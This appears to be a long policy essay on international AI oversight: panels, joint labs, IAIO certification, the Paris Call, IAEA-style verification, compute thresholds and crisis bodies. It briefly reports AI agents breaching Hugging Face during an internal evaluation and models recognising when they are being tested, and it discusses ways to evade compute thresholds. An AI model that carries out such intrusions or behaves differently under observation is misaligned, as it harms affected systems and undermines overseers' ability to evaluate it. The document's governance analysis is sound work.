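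A scheme that tests models just before release can miss harm like the July breach, which occurred while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents. Most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered agents that companies were using internally, but only with the companies' consent. Lawmakers could write regular assessments of developers, like those in the federal bill, to cover internal models without that consent.

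Kalkar and colleagues think current laws concentrate too much on catastrophic risk and frontier companies, and they want evaluators to put more effort into examining how hospitals, employers and others use AI. They note that a model that drafts emails may need no outside check, but the same model probably needs one if it screens job applicants. Both kinds of testing are worthwhile, but a national regulator can usually make an employer open its hiring system to inspection, and an international panel has more to gain from evidence about models used across borders.

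### Joint research

Testing shows what a model does, but often does not explain why or how to build a safer one. Those questions require research. In their 2023 survey of possible institutions, Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together and give them the computing power and access to advanced models that academics usually lack. It would study safety and leave developing more capable systems to others.

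People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. CERN dates from 1954, and its member states fund it. Its main purpose is to provide equipment that no single country could easily afford, above all the Large Hadron Collider. Each member sends two delegates to the governing council, one for the government and one for science, but has a single vote. According to Chatham House, the council decides by simple majority, so no single state can block the rest, unlike at the IPCC.

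Supporters hope a laboratory similar to CERN would produce work that companies undersupply because it benefits everyone, such as reliability tests and tools for auditors. It could also give researchers a well-equipped alternative to working for a technology company. Governments would fund it, and supporters want it to follow CERN's tradition of open science, so a panel could cite its results.

Access is again the weak point, because the laboratory would probably not own the most capable models and would depend on companies to share them. Chatham House suggests that an intergovernmental body might be uniquely placed to negotiate access, but it also lists reasons for companies to refuse. Researchers might need to copy a model to test it properly, and the copy could leak or help a competitor. A separate laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see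 problems as they develop.

Cost and delay are further objections to a joint AI laboratory, though comparing it with the Large Hadron Collider exaggerates them. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to the collider over a decade, while an AI laboratory could start with a modest number of chips and add more. It would still compete for chips and staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

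Kevin Frazier, a law professor who also co-wrote the consortium proposal, doubts that the CERN model would work. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that CERN arose from unusual historical conditions and that particle physics differs from AI research in important ways. European governments founded CERN while rebuilding science after the Second World War, at the urging of prominent physicists such as Niels Bohr. The leading AI laboratories, by contrast, are mostly in the United States and China, which regard each other as rivals in AI. AI researchers are also spread across many institutions and do not need to gather around one machine as particle physicists do.

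Frazier considers an IPCC for AI more feasible than a CERN for AI. It would bring experts together at fixed intervals to agree on what AI systems can do and what threats they pose. It would cost less and suit a field whose researchers work in many places. He was right about feasibility, because the UN now has a panel and nobody has built a CERN for AI.

Frazier's own best example points to something between the two. He wants research to come before regulation, and illustrates this with car safety in the United States. Insurers there realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims, so they funded an institute to run crash tests. It publishes its methods and results, regulators use them to update the rules, and the next cars face harder tests. An IPCC-style body does not produce new evidence of this kind, so if AI companies do not publish the equivalent of crash tests, it will have none to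 assess.

The car institute is also small. According to Frazier, a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs its tests. The METR investigation needed three people, six days on site and a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing. A permanent international team of that kind would cost far less than a laboratory on the scale of CERN, and insurers might help to pay for it if they began to cover losses caused by AI. The team could investigate the next breach within weeks if governments gave it a right of access that did not depend on the company under investigation. There is still a case for a larger laboratory to do long-term research into how training produces unwanted goals, which the team could not do.

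## Adding common standards and certification

A panel would learn more about AI systems from incident reports and model tests, but these would not oblige a developer to change anything. A standard sets out what developers should do. With certification, someone also checks whether a company, product or country meets the standard and vouches for the result.

### From findings to rules

Setting a standard takes more than evidence. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed seven to ten hours to defeat the safeguards of recent models. A regulator could use this measurement to ban companies from releasing any model whose safeguards skilled testers can defeat in under 20 hours. But the measurement doesn't show that the limit should be 20 hours rather than 5 or 100. To choose a limit, the regulator has to weigh the harm from misuse against the benefits lost by holding back a useful product.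 Both international assessments of AI leave such choices to governments.

For now, developers make many of these choices themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical limits, independent audits or clear rules about who makes final decisions. Two companies can therefore follow their own frameworks and still accept very different risks.

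Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set common standards for the most capable systems, help governments put them into practice, and might monitor whether they did. Countries that want to regulate AI but lack the staff to work out the rules would benefit most from the help. Monitoring would matter where governments are tempted to relax the rules to give their own companies an advantage.

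The lightest form of monitoring is self-reporting, which states already do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The most intrusive would be inspections of data centres. A middle option is for an international body to audit whether each state has adopted good rules and enforces them. Ho and colleagues take their main precedents for this from aviation and finance.

### Aviation and money laundering

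*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how both precedents work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results.

ICAO cannot ground planes itself and relies on its members to enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration concludes that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related rules. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

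The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its auditors check whether a state has the right laws and whether those laws work, which they judge by 11 defined outcomes. FATF puts states with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists. According to Ho and colleagues, many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they consider it in their own interest.

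Trager and colleagues consider ICAO and FATF successful. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. However, better aircraft must account for much of the improvement in aviation. The compliance figures show that states adopt FATF's rules, but not that criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues admit is hard to assess.

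### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues would use the same method for AI. Their proposal has three authors in common with Ho and colleagues' paper, and it fills in much of the detail that the earlier one left open. It would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), a name that *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used for a treaty body that might one day make binding rules. The later version needs no such power, because its members would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. It would work as follows:

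1. The IAIO writes minimum standards for civilian AI, together with national regulators and companies. Members may set stricter ones.
2. Each member puts the standards into national law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The IAIO audits the member instead of the companies. It checks whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. If the member passes, the IAIO certifies it.
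5. Members ban imports of AI products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.
6. In a stronger version, a country has to adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate.

The stronger version addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator burdens the government that does it, so each government would rather leave it to others. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they take effect unless governments act to lift them.

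The standards could require each country to license the training and release of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 computing operations. Developers would have to give the regulator information before training began, so the rules could also cover models they never meant to sell, such as the main model in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

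The IAIO would audit governments rather than companies mainly to protect commercial and national secrets. An international inspector who examined a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to build one. Under this design, national regulators make sure models are tested, and the IAIO sees much less. Some secrets could still leak, because the IAIO would need to understand the latest training methods to write good standards. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

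### A country that fails its audit

Suppose a medium-sized country has one successful AI developer, which earns $6 billion a year abroad, $5.4 billion of it from IAIO members. The country has copied the standards into law, but the auditors fail it because its regulator has six employees and has approved every licence without reading the test results.

The IAIO publishes its reasons and withdraws the certificate, and the developer loses its $5.4 billion in sales. Trager and colleagues would also apply the import rule to AI used in developing a product, so a local carmaker that designs its cars with the developer's model could lose its foreign customers. Data centres in the country can no longer buy advanced chips from members. Executives with no previous interest in AI regulation now have a reason to demand a proper regulator.

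Other members could also help the country recover. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and France, the UK and Singapore offered courses. The government in the example could accept similar help and apply for a new audit.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

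The pressure depends on which countries belong to the IAIO. If a large market that buys $3 billion of the developer's products leaves, the country risks only $2.4 billion in sales by ignoring the audit. The remaining members also have less reason to stay, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off a series of exits.

The IAIO would have the least power over the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China. A member that refused American AI products would cut its own companies off from many of the best models, so it might suffer more than the United States. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests align more closely in aviation than in AI.

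Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, because customers can use a foreign model over the internet or download one that its developer has made public. Inspectors also cannot tell from a car which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking and tracing digital goods, but these would work better on honest suppliers than on smugglers. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could also avoid it by moving a project into its military or intelligence services.

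Trade law is a smaller obstacle. According to Trager and colleagues, World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life and health, provided the restrictions are not disguised protectionism, and give states wide discretion over essential security. That discretion would make the scheme easier to defend in court, but it could also let a government use a failed audit as an excuse to shut out a competitor.

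### The Hiroshima reporting framework

No government has to submit to an AI audit of this kind today. The nearest arrangement for companies is the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected and published organisations' reports on how they follow it.

Version 2.0 of the reporting framework came out on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it has different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025.

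Nobody checks whether these organisations' public statements are true. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat said it would check that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but would "not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

Organisations that commit to the code and complete a report also get their logo on the OECD's website. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies a risk in certification schemes that an organisation can display the symbol without doing what it stands for. The OECD listing is not a certificate, but it carries the same risk.

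Public reports still have some value. Journalists and customers can compare a company's answers with its behaviour, and the reports fit fairly well with binding law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety group, which found that 80% of the Hiroshima reporting questions deal with matters covered by the EU's AI Act or its code of practice. Of these, 58% (about 46% of all the questions) match the EU requirements at least partly. A company that complies with EU law has therefore done much of the work for a Hiroshima report, but filing one does not show that the company complies.

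### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made more specific promises on 9 November 2026, at a meeting organised by French President Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed the resulting Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

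The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of these countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. The Call was still open to new endorsements, which may explain the difference. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are on neither list.

The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This commitment is useful because the agents in the July breach were running in an internal evaluation.

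Other promises are looser. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the signatories did not say who decides what is appropriate. Companies are also to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in a country without such standards.

The signatories adopted no deadlines and no common limits on risk. On incidents, they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks teeth. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

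The Call could still lead to something stronger, because Trager and colleagues' design also begins with national regulators that agree on minimum standards. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | What happens to those who fall short |
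|---|---|---|
| ICAO | ICAO audits how states oversee aviation | Other states may bar the country's airlines |
| FATF | FATF audits states' laws and how well they work | FATF puts the state on a public list |
| IAIO (proposed) | The IAIO would audit how states regulate AI | Members would restrict trade with the state |
| Hiroshima framework | The OECD checks that organisations answer every question | Nothing, if the report is complete |
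| Paris Call | Nobody has the task | Nothing |

### Ageing standards, weak tests and company influence

Common standards take a long time to negotiate, and AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms accounted for the whole fall, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^23 two years from now. Its developer would no longer need a licence, although the model would be just as dangerous.

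Cihon and colleagues recommend that certifiers emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as AI changes. This is sensible, but the lasting criteria are the easiest to meet on paper. A company can train all its staff in ethics and still release a dangerous model. A standards body would therefore also need a small expert group authorised to change technical limits between full negotiations.

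Updating a limit does not help if nobody can measure what it limits, and AI capabilities have become harder to measure. A certificate based on a poor test can be worse than no certificate, because it may persuade buyers and regulators to stop checking for problems.

Many useful rules, however, do not depend on better tests. A competent auditor can already check whether a company has basic cybersecurity, which OpenAI's evaluation lacked in July, and whether a national regulator has enough staff and legal powers. Standards could start with rules like these, but limits on dangerous capabilities, which many people want most, would have to wait for better tests.

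Large companies are likely to influence the rules in either case. Trager and colleagues write that a small number of private organisations have most of the expertise needed for technical standards. Two of their paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft. The OECD helped to design the Hiroshima framework, and its *G7 reporting framework* says this work was "informed by leading AI developers". *The HAIP reporting framework*, also from the OECD, summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose motives for reporting included influencing regulation. A leading company might also welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

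Excluding companies would leave the standards to people who know less about the systems, so Trager and colleagues look to voting rules to limit companies' influence. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certifying timber. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so commercial interests cannot outvote the rest. The drafting is less protected than the final vote, because a company's engineers may be the only people who know which tests are easy to pass. Publishing all comments on the drafts, as the IPCC does, would at least show who asked for what.

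### When a panel's findings trigger standards

A standards body needs scientific advice, which the UN Scientific Panel could supply. The simplest link would be for the Panel's findings to trigger stricter standards automatically. For example, governments might agree that developers must meet stricter security rules as soon as the Panel finds that AI gives novices substantial help in making biological weapons. This is attractive because governments would settle their response in advance, and nobody could delay it after the Panel's warning.

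But the Panel would then be deciding when a rule applied, even if it never recommended one. Its July 2026 report drew no confident conclusion on this subject. With an automatic trigger, a more confident finding could cost developers a great deal of money. Companies and governments would have a much stronger reason to lobby the members, nominate sympathetic experts and demand control over the wording. Members might also withhold a finding they believed, or overstate a weak one because they wanted the rule.

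Trust could be damaged if the Panel's findings triggered standards automatically. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the Panel, co-wrote Ho and colleagues' proposal for a standards body, and signed the Paris Call on behalf of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. With an automatic trigger, he would help decide when rules of a kind he had publicly supported took effect, and companies would have good grounds to object.

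Ho and colleagues call for a clear buffer between the experts who form a scientific consensus and the policymakers who act on their states' interests. A duty to respond would preserve that buffer better than an automatic rule. When the Panel reported an agreed warning sign, the standards body would have to meet within, say, 60 days and either change the standard or publish its reasons for keeping it.

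The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, divides the work in a similar way. Its members must reassess their controls in light of the science at least every four years, but they decide what to change. Lobbyists would still care how an AI panel worded its findings, but they would gain less from changing a sentence because the standards body would have to make its own decision.

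## Adding verification, enforcement and crisis powers

Under the certification scheme, international auditors would examine governments, and each government would police its own companies. Verification is more intrusive, because outsiders would check what happens inside a country's data centres. Enforcement would give someone the power to stop a project that breaks the rules or proves too dangerous. Most proposals for verification or enforcement take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, as their starting point.

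### How the IAEA works

A UN conference approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten recount in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 widened its mandate. States accept inspections, known as safeguards, in exchange for access to civil nuclear technology. The process has roughly five stages:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
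2. Each facility keeps accounts of its material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left.
3. Inspectors measure what is there and compare it with the accounts. They also use remote surveillance, satellite images and samples from the surroundings, which can reveal material that the state never declared.
4. The agency's Board of Governors receives the findings. It can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.
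5. The Security Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The IAEA is much better at detecting violations than at ending them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the agency's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. A state can also leave the NPT on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, or decline the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

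Relying on the Security Council for enforcement would be a worse problem for an AI inspectorate, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members and each could veto action against itself.

The inspectorate would check four kinds of thing. The table draws partly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which compares several methods with IAEA practice.

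| What inspectors would check | How | Nearest IAEA practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: how many a country has, who owns them and where they are | A register that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Material accounting |
| Data centres: whether the state has declared them all | Visits, electricity records, satellite and infrared images | Inspections and environmental sampling |
| Training runs: how much computing they use | Cloud providers' records and, eventually, meters on the chips | Remote surveillance |
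| Models: what they can do, and whether thieves could copy them | Tests of abilities and audits of security | No close equivalent for the tests |

Chips are the easiest of the four to control. They are physical objects, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make advanced ones.

### Where to set the compute threshold

Inspectors cannot examine every AI project, so most proposals apply only above a compute threshold. A training run's compute is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second together perform 8 × 10^18 a second, or about 7 × 10^23 a day.

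Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than national laws do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose the lowest threshold, one ten-thousandth of the one proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. The thresholds proposed by Tolga Bilge, who drafted a model treaty, and by Trager and colleagues are between these two. The last column of the table shows how soon the developer's 20,000 chips would reach each threshold.

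| Threshold (operations) | Where it comes from | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | 35 hours |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 14 days |
| 10^26 | A 2023 US executive order, since revoked; a Californian bill that the governor vetoed | 145 days |

A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but also far more harmless ones. At 10^21 operations, a regulator would have to deal with anyone who trained a model on this cluster for more than two minutes.

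Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a third, above which nobody could. Bilge would set the third at 2.5 × 10^25, which the cluster would reach in 36 days.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, and developers can get around a threshold in several ways. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been hidden by splitting it into 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, to get similar abilities with much less computing. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. A model can also become more capable after training if its users let it compute for longer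 before it answers.

Scholefield and colleagues still consider compute thresholds necessary as a first filter. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other people's proposals, then wrote their own. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival. Their treaty is "conditional" because developers could go above the threshold as long as their models did not pose an unacceptable risk. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and they think both the United States and China must join for it to be effective.

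AI safety institutes would set the computing threshold and the method for counting operations, revise both over time, and judge the models. The treaty does not fix every detail, but a training run might proceed under it as follows. The developer from the earlier example rents its 20,000 chips for 90 days, and the threshold is 10^25 operations.

1. **Before training:** The cloud provider identifies its customer and reports how much computing the customer will use. The run will reach about 6 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold on day 15. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. They may also interview staff about safety, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.
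2. **Day 15:** The national safety institute tests the unfinished model, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. It finds nothing alarming and agrees to test again on day 45.
3. **Day 45:** The model now gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The institute asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. The developer argues that its safeguards will block such requests.
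4. **Day 50:** The institute's testers defeat the safeguards in a few hours. The institute rejects the safety case and finds the risk unacceptable.
5. **Day 51:** The government orders a pause and the cloud provider withdraws the chips. International inspectors visit the data centre to confirm that the run has stopped.

The example is easy because the test results are clear. Scholefield and colleagues write that an institute should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that governments should impose a pause if the institute determines that it does. An institute could easily be unsure, in which case the first rule suggests stopping the run and the second allows it to continue.

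Inconclusive test results would be common. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a biological knowledge test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether novices with the model get further than novices without it. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove their systems are safe, although they admit nobody can fully do this yet. A treaty has to choose between these two rules, and the choice decides what happens to most frontier models.

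It also matters which institute tests a model. The most sensitive tests need security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and other institutes would have to accept its results. China, for example, would have to trust the US institute's tests of American models, and vice versa. An institute whose government wants to win an AI race has a reason to be lenient.

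The treaty leaves enforcement to governments, and its listed provisions include no penalty for any that refuse to order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising incentives to join. Governments would also need new domestic laws. Rost says the UK's institute, for example, cannot block a model's release or compel a company to hand one over.

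### The scientists' statement from Venice

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading Chinese and Western AI scientists, agreed on a similar plan in Venice. The group includes the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Gardels reproduces the plan's recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

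One proposal is for an international body that would bring national safety authorities together. It would ensure that each state registers advanced models, requires developers to disclose information and sets "tripwires" for dangerous developments. Over time, it could also verify that states enforce their own rules, and countries could close their markets to states that do not.

The scientists defined their thresholds by what a model can do. Below an "early-warning" level, a model would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, and a state could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than the conditional treaty does. Capability thresholds also work well with computing thresholds, because the amount of computing a project uses can show whether to watch it from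 the start, and tests can then show whether it needs stricter treatment.

The statement refers to "red lines" from an earlier meeting in Beijing. These would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, some of these lines have already been crossed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, carried out a cyberattack. A treaty would now need more precise limits, based for instance on how much damage a system could do and how reliably its developer could stop it.

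The group also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Much of the verification technology a strong treaty needs does not yet exist.

### What inspectors could verify now

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level methods by how close they are to being usable. Some methods appear in more than one group because a simple version may work while a secure one does not.

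- **In use or ready:** visits to data centres, cloud providers' records, electricity monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls, and cutting off a cloud customer.
- **Possible soon:** a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers, and software that confirms a chip's location.
- **In need of research:** meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches inside chips.
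- **Speculative:** chips that start a large training run only when several governments have signed off on it.

Location checks are one method that is nearly ready. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. A network of several dozen servers could narrow down the chip's location, and Ansari cites an estimate that setting up the network and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

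Measuring what the chips are doing is much harder. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record its operations, but its designers built them to find faults, not to withstand an owner who wants to cheat. The H100 also has a protected area that can prove which program it ran, but when Ansari wrote, this did not yet work across the many chips in a frontier training run. In tests, software recognised AI training from a computer cluster's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but no one in those tests was trying to hide the training.

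Ansari's main finding is that the methods most useful for a treaty are mostly the least mature. Secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and installing them in enough of the world's chips would take another four years. If work began now, enough chips would have them some time between 2032 and 2034. By then, governments may have lost much of their influence over chipmaking. Ansari estimates that the industry will stay concentrated enough for governments to require the meters until some time between 2032 and 2036.

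Older chips would remain outside the system for years. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that this is tolerable because the Montreal Protocol also allowed years for phasing out the chemicals it banned. But unlike old refrigerators that used those chemicals, thousands of old chips can be combined to build something dangerous. Smugglers also move new chips. Gomes cites a US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

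Developers may also stop needing one large data centre to train a model. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected by the ordinary internet. These models are far behind the frontier, and nobody knows whether the method can produce frontier models. If it can, there will be no obvious site to inspect.

No chip will be completely secure against a government that owns it and has a specialised laboratory, but Ansari thinks complete security is unnecessary. Although a state could tamper with a few chips, tampering with thousands would be too expensive, so it would be enough if tampering left marks that an inspector could find. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more worrying because it would affect every chip in the batch.

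Ansari's ratings are one person's reading of published research, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. A modest treaty would not have to wait for better chips, because inspectors can already visit a declared data centre and check whether its machines are running. That is enough to confirm that a cluster has shut down completely, but not that a busy cluster is running weather forecasts instead of training a prohibited model.

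### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss an "IAEA for AI", usually with serious reservations:

- Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, because it spreads easily and changes quickly.
- AI develops faster than international institutions can respond.
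- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- The bombing of Hiroshima convinced governments that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and no event has produced the same agreement about AI.
- The IAEA itself has had trouble enforcing its rules.

For an inspectorate, the most serious difference between uranium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. A country that steals uranium has to transport it, and its owner can notice that it is gone. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the copy can be copied again. A frontier model's files can be very large, which makes theft somewhat easier to notice, but an inspector has no way to recover every copy. The conditional treaty therefore requires security audits before any theft has happened.

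Rost makes a different objection, which would hold even if nobody stole anything. An inspector can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without being able to build a bomb. Judging an AI model is harder, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in one study Rost cites, which makes this worse. An inspector might then need to be about as capable as the model to be sure of the result.

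Defenders reply that inspectors should concentrate on things they can count. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control and concluded that the problems of verification for AI could become manageable if governments focused on chips and prepared the technology and institutions early. Hatz adds that an analogy can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows which mistakes to avoid.

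In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. An AI treaty that froze development while one country was ahead would risk rejection for the same reason.

Baker's reply works well for a treaty that only limits computing, because inspectors would not have to judge any model. It works much less well for the conditional treaty, which depends on that judgement at every test. But a fixed limit, though easier to verify, follows the actual risk less closely. It would stop safe and useful models along with dangerous ones, and governments would find it much harder to accept.

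### Responding to a crisis

Inspectors check whether parties are keeping an agreement, but in a crisis governments may have to act within hours, perhaps against a system from a country that has broken no rule or from a criminal group outside any agreement. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) therefore proposed separate bodies for verification and crisis response. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up a regime like those for arms control to monitor chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would watch for wider dangers and coordinate the response when something went wrong.

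Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, was also one of the people behind the 2023 proposal for a panel that only assessed evidence. Eurasia Group's plan includes such a panel as a third body, so at least one supporter of an assessment-only panel wanted other institutions to carry out the remaining functions.

The model for the board is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the global financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses that could spread between countries. The AI board would bring together national AI regulators and standards bodies for the same purpose. It would also work closely with large technology companies, because Eurasia Group thinks they matter to political stability in the way the biggest banks matter to financial stability.

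In July 2026, such a board could have sent Hugging Face's description of the intrusion to every frontier developer and asked each to check its own agents that day. The board would have needed an up-to-date contact list and companies willing to answer, but little legal power.

A board made up of AI safety institutes could agree on the right response to a dangerous system but be unable to stop it, because its members might lack the power to act. The Financial Stability Board cannot order a bank to do anything, but the central banks and regulators that belong to it can, because they have strong powers in their own countries. Few AI safety institutes have comparable powers over developers.

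Chips with remote off-switches would provide a real emergency power. Ansari describes a design in which each chip slows down or stops unless its licence is regularly renewed. The licence issuer, which today would probably be the United States, could shut down data centres in other countries, whereas even the IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. Most governments would refuse to depend on such chips. They would more readily accept licences that need approval from a majority of a group of governments, but a crisis may not leave enough time to reach a majority.

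The US and China have come closest so far to creating a crisis mechanism. After Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The channel could keep one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not commit either side to stopping the agent, and it leaves out every other country.

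### Who supports international oversight

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight". AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

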